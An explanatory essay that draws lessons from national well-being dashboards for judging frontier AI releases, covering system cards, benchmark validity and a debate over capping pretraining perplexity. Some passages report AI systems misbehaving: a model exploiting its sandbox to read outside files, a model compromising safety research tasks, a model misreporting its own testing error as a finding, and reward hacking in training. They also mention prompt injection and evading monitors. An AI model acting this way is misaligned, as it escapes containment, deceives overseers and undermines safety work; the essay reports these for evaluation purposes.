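# Multi-Indicator Dashboards for Evaluating Frontier AI: Lessons from National Well-being Statistics

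## Headline numbers, indices and dashboards

A multi-indicator dashboard shows a set of measurements side by side without combining them into one score. National statistical agencies have built such dashboards since the 2000s because gross domestic product (GDP), the number people most often use to judge how a country is doing, leaves out much of what they care about. Companies and governments that evaluate frontier AI, meaning the most capable current general-purpose models, face a similar problem, but they start with many test results for each model and no single number comparable to GDP. Someone has to use these results to make one release decision: deploy the model, deploy it with restrictions, or hold it back.

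### GDP and the attempts to get beyond it

GDP is the market value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a quarter or a year. "Final" means that the flour a baker buys does not count separately from the bread. GDP includes the clean-up that a government pays a firm to do after a flood, but not the work of a parent who stays home to look after a child.

Economists designed GDP to track changes in the scale of economic activity, and people only later began using it as a proxy for well-being. According to *Counting What Counts* (2026), a report by the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, governments now rely on GDP to allocate resources and identify recessions, international organisations use it to sort countries into groups, and the media and the public treat it as shorthand for progress. Much of this reliance is due to convenience. GDP is a single figure that is published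 every quarter and is easy to compare across countries and years, whereas several of the indicators the group would like to see alongside it lag by two to four years.

Simon Kuznets, one of the architects of national income accounting, warned the US Senate in 1934 that a nation's welfare "can scarcely be inferred from a measurement of national income". He pointed out that a total does not show who gets the income, or how hard and unpleasant the work of earning it was. The expert group adds cases in which output grew while other things that matter got worse. In Eastern Africa, between the early 2000s and the mid-2010s, median GDP per person rose from $509 to $846 a year while the biodiversity intactness index, an estimate of how much of a region's original wildlife survives, fell from 73% to 68%. In Northern America, GDP grew strongly from 2000 to 2020, but healthy life expectancy stalled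 in the early 2010s and began to fall before the COVID-19 pandemic.

Economists first tried to improve on GDP with a better single number. Bizikova, Wagner and Adhikari begin their short history of the alternatives with William Nordhaus and James Tobin's Measure of Economic Welfare and Herman Daly and John Cobb's Index of Sustainable Economic Welfare, which accounted for income distribution and the depletion of natural resources. The Human Development Index, which the UN Development Programme first published in 1990, combines income with health and education and is still the best-known alternative to GDP.

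The movement's standard text is the 2009 report of a commission that the French president Nicolas Sarkozy convened under the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi. The commission wanted official statistics to "shift emphasis from measuring economic production to measuring people's well-being", and to set well-being in the context of sustainability. Official bodies acted on this quickly. The UK's Office for National Statistics began its national well-being programme in 2010. In 2011 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, launched its Better Life Index, a website where visitors choose how much each topic counts. Bhutan, Canada, Ecuador, Italy and New Zealand have also introduced their own dashboards.

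The latest step came from the United Nations, whose member states asked in the 2024 Pact for the Future for a limited set of indicators to complement GDP. The Secretary-General appointed the expert group in May 2025, and in May 2026 it proposed a dashboard of 31 indicators. Five concern peace, human rights and respect for the planet; fourteen describe how people live now; six cover inequality and exclusion; and six track the stocks that future well-being depends on, from machinery to trust. About half come directly from the UN's existing Sustainable Development Goals, so countries can start immediately with data they already collect, according to UNCTAD's *Counting what counts*. The proposal is unfinished in places. For instance, the group concedes that nobody yet has good indicators of resilience.

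### Five terms

An *indicator* is a single measured quantity that stands for something that matters. In the UN proposal, intentional homicides per 100,000 people stand for crime. In AI, a model's score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that even specialists find hard, stands for expert-level knowledge and reasoning. The exam is a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and a large share of AI indicators are benchmark scores. Any indicator can mislead. A country with few murders may still have a lot of burglary. The abilities of AI models are particularly uneven. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, reports that a Google model earned a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, while the best model at the time on a test of reading analogue clocks was right 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for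 people.

A *domain* is a group of indicators about one area. The two indicators in the UN dashboard's health domain are healthy life expectancy at birth and the share of babies with low birthweight. An AI counterpart is the cyber domain in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model. That domain includes four tests of how well the model finds or exploits flaws in software.

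A *dashboard* shows a set of indicators together without adding them up. The UN's 31 indicators form one, as does the benchmark table on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* product page, which lists five models' results on fourteen benchmarks and gives no total. The new model leads on most benchmarks, but Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is ahead on a test of business workflows, by 53.9% to 51.4%. Readers have to judge whether that matters for what they want a model to do.

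A *composite index* combines several indicators into a single number using a stated formula. The Human Development Index is the classic example. The overall score on FrontierCode, a coding benchmark from the company Cognition, is a small composite index that combines hidden tests of whether code works with weighted marks for its quality. The formula can strongly affect the result. When Anthropic let Fable 5.1 work harder on each task, the model produced working code for more tasks, but its overall score peaked at medium effort because FrontierCode fails any submission that changes a file outside the task, even if the change is correct or helpful.

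A *headline measure* is a number, or one of a few, that somebody picks to represent a larger set in public. Either a composite index or a plain indicator can serve as one. GDP is the headline measure of the national accounts. The members of the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP could not agree on an equivalent for well-being, so they offered two illustrations. The simpler one adjusts household disposable income per person upward for countries with less inequality than a fixed reference level and downward for countries with more. The closest equivalent in AI is the Arena score, a chess-style rating based on people's votes between rival models' answers. Stanford HAI uses it to describe competition between the United States and China and between companies, the top four of which were within 25 points of one another in March 2026.

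### How developers evaluate a model before release

While a model is still training, Anthropic evaluates several snapshots of it, then judges the level of risk from both the release candidate and the trend that led up to it. Some of the tests use a "helpful-only" version without the usual safeguards, because a model's refusal to answer a question about pathogens doesn't show whether it could have answered.

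Capability evaluations measure what a model can do. Developers mostly use benchmarks to test ordinary work such as coding or legal analysis. For dangerous abilities, they add red teaming, in which experts try to get harmful help from the model, and uplift trials, which measure how much further people get with the model's help than without it. In Anthropic's red teaming on chemical and biological weapons, each expert rated the model's help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (insights that only a world-leading specialist could give).

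Safety evaluations test how a model behaves and how well its safeguards hold. They check whether it refuses harmful requests, whether it also refuses harmless ones that only sound harmful, and whether it lies to its user. They also check whether an attacker can take over an AI agent by hiding instructions in a web page the agent reads, which is called prompt injection. To test for behavior such as lying, Anthropic runs an automated audit in which other AI models conduct more than 4,000 investigations of each model under test.

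Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 itself, but it also used findings from external evaluators in its risk judgements and launch decision. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, tested the model's ability to do AI research. Another evaluator found that Mythos 5.1 had exploited a flaw in its sandbox, the isolated computing environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity and reported it publicly.

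The developer then compares the evidence with risk thresholds it wrote down in advance. Anthropic's are in its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's are in its Preparedness Framework. A developer can still release a model that crosses a threshold. OpenAI announced in its *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra that the model was its first to reach the framework's Critical level for cyber capability, and that it was releasing the model with much stronger protections.

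A *system card* is a developer's published report on the tests and risks of its own model. It usually appears on the day of release, and most of what the public knows about a new model's safety comes from it. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian institute Simula, compares the card for an earlier Anthropic model with four older ones and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The reviewers found that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, because these depend on in-house test software or on settings that the public cannot use. They also objected that Anthropic placed a worrying result beneath a reassuring headline. The UK's AI Security Institute had found Mythos 5 about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks. The reviewers found similar weaknesses in the OpenAI and Google cards,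 and credited Anthropic with disclosing more than either company about how its models compare with competitors'.

### What lands on the decision-maker's desk

Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September 2026, is more than 200 pages long and covers seven areas.

| Area | Pages (approx.) | One result among many |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic-risk thresholds | 31 | 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic treats anything above 0.80 as notable |
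| Cyber | 14 | As good as or better than Mythos 5 across Anthropic's internal tests |
| Safeguards and harmlessness | 18 | Bad answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models |
| Agentic safety | 13 | Anthropic's most robust model so far on an external prompt-injection benchmark |
| Alignment (whether the model behaves as its developer intends) | 49 | Slightly worse overall than Opus 5, better than Mythos 5 |
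| Model welfare (whether the model might have interests of its own) | 27 | Mildly positive about its own circumstances |
| Capabilities | 40 | 65.0% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools |

By a rough count, the contents list has about a hundred separate tests and assessments. Around 35 are capability benchmarks, and the summary table at the start of their chapter shows fewer than half of these. Many of the hundred have separate scores with and without tools, at several levels of effort, or for several earlier models.

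The results are mixed even within a narrow area such as biological and chemical weapons. Mythos 5.1 passed Anthropic's mark on both virology tasks, and it scored 0.58 on a test of practical virology knowledge where human experts had averaged 0.221. On a test of designing DNA that evades gene-synthesis companies' screening, it met every criterion for only one of ten pathogens, well short of even the "low concern" level. Anthropic doubts that this last test measures anything useful and intends to drop it. Biology experts gave the model's help a median of 2 out of 4. Two chemists rated it as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it zero.

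Anthropic concluded from this that it should treat the model as able to help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, but that the model could not replace the rare experts whom a team would need to develop a new one. It then released the model as Fable 5.1, which anyone can use and which has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and as Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards and is only for vetted users. Anthropic reached this decision by judgement, and it may well have been right, but a reader of the card cannot tell how different the numbers would have had to be to change it. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, made the same complaint about the card for the next model in the series, calling marginal decisions about the risk thresholds "a function of vibes", while granting that most of them turn out well.

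Statistical agencies have worked on similar problems for decades. They have had to choose what to measure, put measures as different as homicides and incomes on a common scale, decide how much weight to give each and whether to combine them at all, and keep governments from making the figures look better than they are. But a well-being dashboard informs many decisions over many years, and its readers can look again when the next figures arrive. An AI developer deciding whether to release a model makes a single choice at a particular time, and it has usually built the model and run most of the tests itself. Which of the agencies' design choices carry over to that kind of decision?

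## Deciding whether one number is enough

Before an agency picks indicators, it has to decide whether it wants a set of them or one better number. That depends on how people will use the figures. Some want to follow a trend, such as whether life in a country is improving or whether AI is advancing faster than last year. Some want to rank countries or models. Others want to find weaknesses to fix. A few have to make a decision, such as where to spend a health budget or whether to release a model.

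One number is often enough for following a trend, and for ranking when everybody cares about roughly the same thing. It is no use for finding weaknesses, because adding scores together hides them. It is enough for a decision if the decision-maker would treat two cases with the same number alike even when their component scores differ. Otherwise, the decision-maker needs to see at least some of those scores.

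### One dial for speed and fuel

The commission led by Stiglitz, Sen and Fitoussi gave the best-known argument against a single number in its 2009 report. A driver needs to know both the car's speed and how much fuel is left, and one number that combined them would not help. The commission was writing about sustainability, and thought statisticians should measure how well people live now separately from whether they can go on living that way.

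Suppose the meter adds kilometres per hour to litres of fuel. A reading of 110 could mean 100 km/h with 10 litres in the tank, or 60 km/h with 50 litres. If the speed limit is 80 km/h, the first driver should brake and look for a petrol station, while the second can carry on. The sum is accurate in both cars, but neither driver can use it to decide what to do. Giving fuel a different weight doesn't fix this, because a fast car and a slow car could still have the same reading with different amounts of fuel.

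The analogy makes dashboards look a little better than they are, though. A driver has only a couple of instruments to watch, and the right response to each is obvious. A driver also never has to say whether the car is doing better overall than it was last year, which voters and finance ministers regularly ask about their countries.

### When the indicators disagree

The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP accepts that a dashboard is the right tool for finding strengths and weaknesses and for choosing policies to address them. But if one indicator improves while another gets worse, or if all of them improve at different speeds, a dashboard doesn't show whether the country is better off overall, or by how much. In Eastern Africa, for example, incomes rose by about two thirds while wildlife declined. GDP does provide an overall answer, and the group considers its narrowness both a strength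 and a limitation.

Many of the people the group consulted warned that too much complexity could leave GDP as the default benchmark. When an agency declines to publish a summary number, people use whichever one already exists.

The group wanted governments to report one or a few headline indices regularly alongside GDP, but its members could not agree on one. The simpler of its two illustrations, income adjusted for inequality, uses data that already exist. The more ambitious one starts from the same adjusted income and lowers it for each further dimension, such as health or environmental quality, in which a country falls short of a benchmark. This requires deciding how much income a year of life expectancy, for example, is worth. Researchers have estimated that trade-off from people's preferences, but they have not yet done so for several of the other dimensions.

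Even the simpler option needs a value judgement about how much a society minds inequality, and the verdict can turn on it. One way to write such an index, for illustration, is

$$\text{adjusted income} = \text{income} \times \left(\frac{1-G}{1-G_0}\right)^{a}$$

where $G$ is the Gini index (0 if everyone has the same income, 1 if one person has all of it), $G_0$ is a fixed reference level, and $a$ sets how strongly inequality counts. Suppose that average income rises by 5% while the Gini index goes from 0.30 to 0.34. With $a = 1$, adjusted income falls by 1%. With $a = 0.5$, it rises by 2%. Nobody has made a statistical error in either case, and better data would not show which value of $a$ is right. That may be part of the reason why the group could not agree.

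The group's best argument for an index is that whoever builds one has to state the weights. A minister who looks at 31 indicators and concludes that the country is doing well has also weighed them, but nobody else can inspect how. So has an AI developer that reads a hundred test results and decides to release. People who favour dashboards tend to overlook this advantage of a formula. But it is not enough to justify the merged meter in the car, whose weights are also explicit.

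### Perplexity as a common yardstick

Perplexity became a serious candidate for a single shared number in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI developers should use it to compare their models and inform common safety standards.

Perplexity comes from the way developers train language models. In the first stage, pretraining, a model goes through an enormous amount of text and learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as solving problems or writing code, and the training procedure rewards outputs that score well. Perplexity measures the result of pretraining alone. Researchers take a text that the model has never seen, go through it token by token, and record the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next.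 The pretraining loss $L$ is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities, and perplexity is the exponential of the loss:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}), \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens in the text and $x_i$ is the token in position $i$. If the model gives every correct token a probability of one quarter, the loss is about 1.39 and the perplexity is 4, which is the same uncertainty as a choice among four equally likely options. Lower is better for both measures, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

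OpenAI measures its models' loss on internal code that it keeps out of their training data. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that models began to solve open mathematical problems once the loss reached about 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. That drop seems small compared with how much the models' abilities grew, which suggests that equal steps in loss need not be equal steps in ability.

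Pachocki trusts this number over a large set of benchmarks because of a view about where a model's intelligence comes from. In Pachocki's view, the many techniques developers use to get particular skills out of a model mostly harness an intelligence that comes from the much simpler process of training a good predictor on a very large body of text, and this number measures that predictor directly. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that loss has also held up well as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

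Under the proposal, developers would agree on shared limits, set using perplexity together with "other measurements". They would promise to stay below each limit until they had passed a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring how their models behave. The number would therefore be used both to follow a trend and to trigger a decision to stop.

A single number is fairly good for following a trend. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the results OpenAI released for its models since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Someone reading benchmark tables could easily miss a change this sharp.

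But the same graph has a long flat stretch, which is a reason for caution. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved a great deal in those years, mostly through later training and the shift to models that reason at length before they answer. Someone who followed loss alone would have concluded that the models had barely improved. The philosopher Toby Ord suggests that the recent acceleration could be partly an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the graph's shape but does not rule it out.

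### Three objections to a limit on loss

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), replied with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in which he published Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can, for example, help forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

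Loss does not register what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's internal capability index. These are the figures as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists them:

| Model | Pretraining loss (approx.) | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
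| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have nearly equal losses, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher on the index. GPT-4.5 is a bigger problem for a limit on loss, because it has the lowest loss in the table but scores 12 points below o3. Such a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3 (凤凰网, *Anthropic回应AI限速设想*, 2026). Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly the same loss, but their index scores are 130, 133 and 140. The index is itself a single number, and a competitor of OpenAI calculates it, but the argument needs only that o1 was a much stronger model than GPT-4o, which few users of both would dispute.

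The second drawback is that a developer can easily make the number look worse. Under a limit, a developer wants a high loss, and small changes to the training set-up or the test format can raise it without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A model that never outputs the letter Z can still be extremely capable, but it gives a probability of zero to every token that contains a Z. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a single Z in the test text makes the average loss infinite, and the model complies with any limit. Auditors would catch that, but they would find it harder to judge a company that changed how it splits text into tokens, or that began to train for an objective other than predicting the next token, since either change might have an honest reason. Still,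 Larsen and colleagues consider a limit on perplexity less open to gaming than a promise to write a convincing safety case, because the limit at least refers to something concrete.

Kaplan also fears that if the limit stops companies from improving pretraining, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". A model that learns from rewards can learn to collect them in ways its developer did not intend. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for this training, and according to 凤凰网 it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. This objection seems the most serious of the three. A better test set or a stricter auditor could reduce the other two problems, but the limit itself would push developers towards this risk even if they all reported their loss honestly.

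Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress would escape a limit, using 19 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download, released from January 2025 to July 2026. Ivanov measured the perplexity of each underlying pretrained model, then fitted a linear equation that predicts the finished model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of many benchmarks, from the logarithm of that perplexity and the release date. The coefficient on release date implies that scores rose 6.9 points a year at fixed perplexity. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so capability at fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as the open-weight frontier, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% to 75%.

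If the result carries over to the leading closed models, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov thinks this transfer is far from certain, and there is reason to expect a smaller slowdown than the estimate implies. The 19 models come from a period when developers were free to improve pretraining. Under a cap, they would move people and computing power to whatever was still allowed, as Kaplan expects. The result hardly changed when Ivanov repeated the calculation with web text and with a miscellaneous mixture. This eases critics' worry that OpenAI's figures were misleading because OpenAI measures perplexity on code, which recent models train on more heavily.

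There are two more difficulties, one much easier to solve than the other. Each company measures loss on its own private code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of OpenAI's and Anthropic's curves but not their levels. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fix this fairly easily by building a shared test set. They worry more that, while the limit holds, researchers would keep discovering better training methods that they were not yet allowed to use at full scale. A thief could pass these methods on to another developer, and a company that broke the agreement could catch up very quickly.

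Still, the two chief scientists are closer together than the headlines about their exchange imply, and nobody in this debate defends basing a decision on a single number alone. Pachocki mentioned "other measurements" from the start and listed the neglect of later training among the proposal's problems. Kaplan would keep loss and add three measures: how capable the model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Larsen and colleagues support a perplexity limit as one part of a larger scheme, though they prefer other ways of slowing development.

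### A tie on the index and a gap at work

A number that describes the finished model might work better. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, for example, places models on one capability scale using many benchmarks, including plenty on which reinforcement learning improves scores.

A single number works for a general ranking. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives autumn 2026 scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Few people would dispute placing these three models close together near the top. But Epoch AI also calculates the index separately for particular fields. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, while in software engineering it scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167. The gaps are small, but a software company choosing by overall score would have picked GPT-6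 Astra even though Fable 5.1 scored higher in software engineering.

Epoch AI then tested models on tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results against the standard it applies to employees. The score is the share of items on a marking scheme that the work satisfies, and 100% means that Epoch AI would be happy to hand the task over (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In October, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 led with an average of 65% each, so at that point two models that were nearly tied on the index were also tied on these tasks.

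In the November round, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of the index. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on the index. None of the six met the employee standard on any task. An organisation much like Epoch AI would have correctly learned from the index that both models were excellent, but not that Claude Fable 5.2 was much more useful to it.

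The result comes from one organisation's work in a handful of categories, and a different employer might find a smaller gap or the opposite one. It shows that two models can reach the same total with different strengths, so an employer who needs particular strengths has to check for them. It does not show that the index is wrong.

The grades have the same weakness on a smaller scale, because a score of 65% is also an average. Hong and colleagues say that it describes a failed task, one that a manager would reject or send back. The points may come from the easier items. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. A marker can award points for layout, code and a clear summary even when the experiment is unusable. Looking at single tasks was more informative.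 Epoch AI found that Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart in one try, removed that task from the test, and now partly automates it.

### One number, a few or many

A single number is enough when people want to know one thing and seeing the underlying data would not change what they do. It is enough for tracking the pace of pretraining, as long as the publisher notes that the curve excludes reinforcement learning. It is also enough for a rough ranking of models for readers with no particular task in mind. In both cases a mistake does little harm and can be corrected when the next figures are published.

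A few headline measures suit people who need an overall picture but would respond differently to changes in different parts of it. Each measure should track a problem that might not show up in the others, and there should be few enough to remember, like the seven the UK uses for national well-being. Pretraining loss and Kaplan's three additions would make a reasonable set for judging how fast AI development should go. If models suddenly became much better at evading their monitors, a developer would have reason to slow down even if the other three measures had not changed.

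Anyone who has to find a weakness or decide on a release needs the full dashboard. Two models could have the same total score even though one reliably refuses to help with a biological weapon and the other writes better code, and no developer should treat them alike. A single indicator can still help developers decide when to stop. If a model crosses an agreed limit for loss, they have a reason to stop, but a model within the limit may be another o1, so they still have to run the remaining tests.

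A developer with a full dashboard should also choose a few headline measures and publish them beside it. Otherwise journalists, investors and customers will choose their own, probably capability scores, because those are the easiest numbers to find and compare.

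## Choosing domains and indicators

A full dashboard needs a list of areas to cover and at least one measurement for each. A dashboard built from existing tests covers whatever somebody found easy to test. Anyone evaluating AI models is tempted to build one this way because so many tests already exist. *Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 416 candidate test sets from the technical reports of 117 language models released between 2025 and April 2026. The UK's statisticians instead started with a question to the public.

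### How the UK chose its measures

The Office for National Statistics (ONS) launched its well-being programme in November 2010 with a national debate on the question "What matters to you?", which drew more than 34,000 responses. The ONS used these responses, further research and advice from an expert group to choose ten domains: health, relationships, personal well-being, education and skills, personal finance, where people live, how they spend their time (called "what we do"), the economy, the environment and governance. "What we do" covers jobs, but also volunteering, sport and visits to nature, which a list based on economic data would probably have left out.

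In October 2022 the agency began a review. Early research found that the ten domains still matched what people cared about, so the agency kept them and reviewed only the 44 measures inside them. It surveyed the public and ran a separate survey of users. The user survey drew 120 responses and about 600 comments, most of which asked for more measures. The agency also commissioned focus groups with LGBT+, Black and Arab adults, because its earlier research had shown these groups were more likely to report low well-being. An advisory group with members from government departments, charities and the OECD met four times.

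The reviewers looked for measures that filled a gap, showed inequality, covered the whole UK, and came out at least once a year with little delay. They treated these as aims rather than minimum requirements, and capped the total at around 60 so that the agency could manage quarterly updates. They added 22 measures, removed six and replaced one, bringing the total to 60.

Many of the additions came from the consultation. Focus group participants often talked about being treated fairly, so the agency added a measure of fair treatment. Users asked for more on public services, and the agency added measures of satisfaction with healthcare, education, the police and the courts. It also added measures of income inequality, the gender pay gap, digital exclusion, air pollution and the state of rivers and lakes.

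The review also paired subjective measures, which record what people feel or think, with objective ones, which record facts about their lives and surroundings. The health domain already included people's satisfaction with their health, so the ONS added the share of people with conditions such as cancer or diabetes. To the economy domain, which already covered unemployment, inflation and public debt, it added a measure of consumer confidence. The two kinds of measure can disagree, and the disagreement is informative. Some measures combine both kinds, such as healthy life expectancy, which the ONS user guide notes is based on death statistics and people's own ratings of their health.

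The reasons for removing measures are at least as useful to someone building an AI dashboard. Satisfaction with household income was dropped because it correlated strongly with two measures that stayed. The share of people reporting a disability was dropped because it was unclear whether a rise was good or bad, and because the figure did not show how disabled people were doing. A mental well-being score was dropped partly because it was updated only every three years.

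The agency also reversed four measures. It used to report the share of people with very high ratings for life satisfaction, happiness and feeling that life is worthwhile, and the share with very low anxiety. It now reports the share with low ratings on the first three and the share with high anxiety. The survey questions did not change, but the dashboard now draws attention to the people who are struggling.

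Eight of the 60 measures had no data when the new dashboard appeared in July 2023. One of them, a measure of how easily people can travel to places they value, still had no data in the user guide to the 2026 framework, but the ONS keeps it on the list.

### The UN group's rules for an indicator

The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP had a harder task because its indicators have to be usable in countries with very different statistical offices. It favoured indicators that are relevant to policy, follow internationally agreed methods and make sense to a lay reader. It also wanted regular data that covered a large share of the world's population and that statisticians could compare across countries and break down by group.

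The group restricted the dashboard to outcomes. It considers research, well-governed technology and effective government important for well-being, but classes them as "enablers" and leaves them out to keep the dashboard easy to interpret. A country can spend a lot on research even as its people's health declines and loneliness increases.

The group sorts indicators into tiers according to how ready they are:

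- Tier I indicators are conceptually clear and have an established international method. Regular data exist for at least half of the countries, and half of the population, in every region where the indicator is relevant.
- Tier II indicators are also clear and have an established method, but countries do not yet produce them regularly.
- Tier III indicators have no established method yet.

In the report's annex, 20 of the 31 indicators are in Tier I and 11 are in Tier II. The group tried to keep Tier III indicators out of the first version, but future indicators may start in that tier.

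Tier I status guarantees less than its definition suggests. Figures on violence by intimate partners exist for nearly 80% of countries, but only for 2018. The annual series on biodiversity stops in 2014. The main text gives subjective well-being as an example of Tier II, yet the annex puts life satisfaction in Tier I because the polling company Gallup collects it in more than 140 countries every year. These figures come mostly from a private supplier, and the group wants governments to run their own surveys. Relying on a private supplier is a worse problem for an AI dashboard, because the supplier is often the company that built the model.

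The group included some indicators on the dashboard even though many countries lack data for them. Only 33% of countries in conflict produce figures on conflict deaths, and only 18% of countries have data on satisfaction with public services. The report also lists what the dashboard measures badly or not at all, including mental health and most of social cohesion beyond loneliness.

The group also warns that some violations, such as torture, forced disappearances and extrajudicial killings, "cannot be meaningfully reduced to metrics". A government that tortured twelve people last year and nine this year does not deserve a better score. The group therefore wants its five indicators for peace, human rights and respect for the planet to be used alongside normative commitments, qualitative monitoring and strong institutional safeguards.

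Most of these rules transfer easily to AI. For instance, the size of a developer's safety team is an enabler, so it belongs outside the dashboard. But the rule about outcomes is hard to apply to an unreleased model, which has no outcomes yet. A homicide rate counts events that have happened, while a score on a test of harmful requests predicts what will happen when millions of people use the model. The reliability of that prediction depends on whether the test measures the right thing.

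### Whether a test measures what its name promises

Psychologists call this property *construct validity*. They developed the idea for things like personality, which no one can observe directly. A test has high construct validity if its score is good evidence for claims about the thing it is meant to measure.

Researchers check this by examining whether the questions cover all the important parts of the subject and whether scores predict what happens in real settings. They also check that scores correlate with those from tests of similar things and not with those from tests of different things. Consistent results are not enough. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, points out that a benchmark can reproduce its score reliably while leaving out a large part of its subject.

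*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the largest check on how AI researchers handle this. The review started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model cut them to 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then read the remaining articles and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each article, they recorded the phenomenon the benchmark was meant to measure, the task, the scoring method and the evidence for the article's claims.

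About 78% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. This is a problem for safety, because alignment benchmarks often target ideas that people disagree about, such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 12% took all their questions from data that was easy to get, and another 27% took some of their questions from such data. Only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

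A convenient source of questions can make a benchmark misleading, as one of the reviewers' examples shows. Some benchmarks reuse problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Because its problem writers choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, a model's score does not predict how it will do on larger numbers, which language models have had difficulty with.

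The review has limits. When two people reviewed the same article, they agreed only moderately. Because Bean and colleagues covered conference papers, they also missed benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, and system cards rely on many of those. We have no particular reason to think the missing benchmarks are better than the ones they reviewed.

For *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre collected about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024. They started with one well-known critique, followed its references and the later papers that cited it, and repeated the process with the papers they found. They grouped the criticisms into nine types, including poor documentation, weak construct validity, narrow coverage, commercial pressure and gaming. Because they searched only for criticism, their review can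 identify problems but can't estimate how common they are.

Their most memorable case is an image model that seemed very good at spotting collapsed lungs in X-rays. Other researchers found that it was really spotting chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat the condition. On images without chest drains, its performance fell by more than 20%. The labels and scoring were correct, but the model still could not do what a hospital would have bought it for.

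### Safety scores that rise with capability

A safety benchmark can have a similar flaw if its score mostly depends on how capable a model is. A developer could then raise the score by training a larger model and advertise the result as progress on safety. Critics call this practice safetywashing. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how many benchmarks allowed it.

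They first gave each model a single capability score. They put the results of general tests, such as mathematics problems and exam questions, in a table $B$ with one row per model and one column per test, and rescaled every column to the same mean and spread. A standard technique, principal component analysis, then found the combination of tests along which the models differed most. If $PC_1$ is the list of weights in that combination, the score for model $i$ is

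$$\text{capability}_i = (B \cdot PC_1)_i$$

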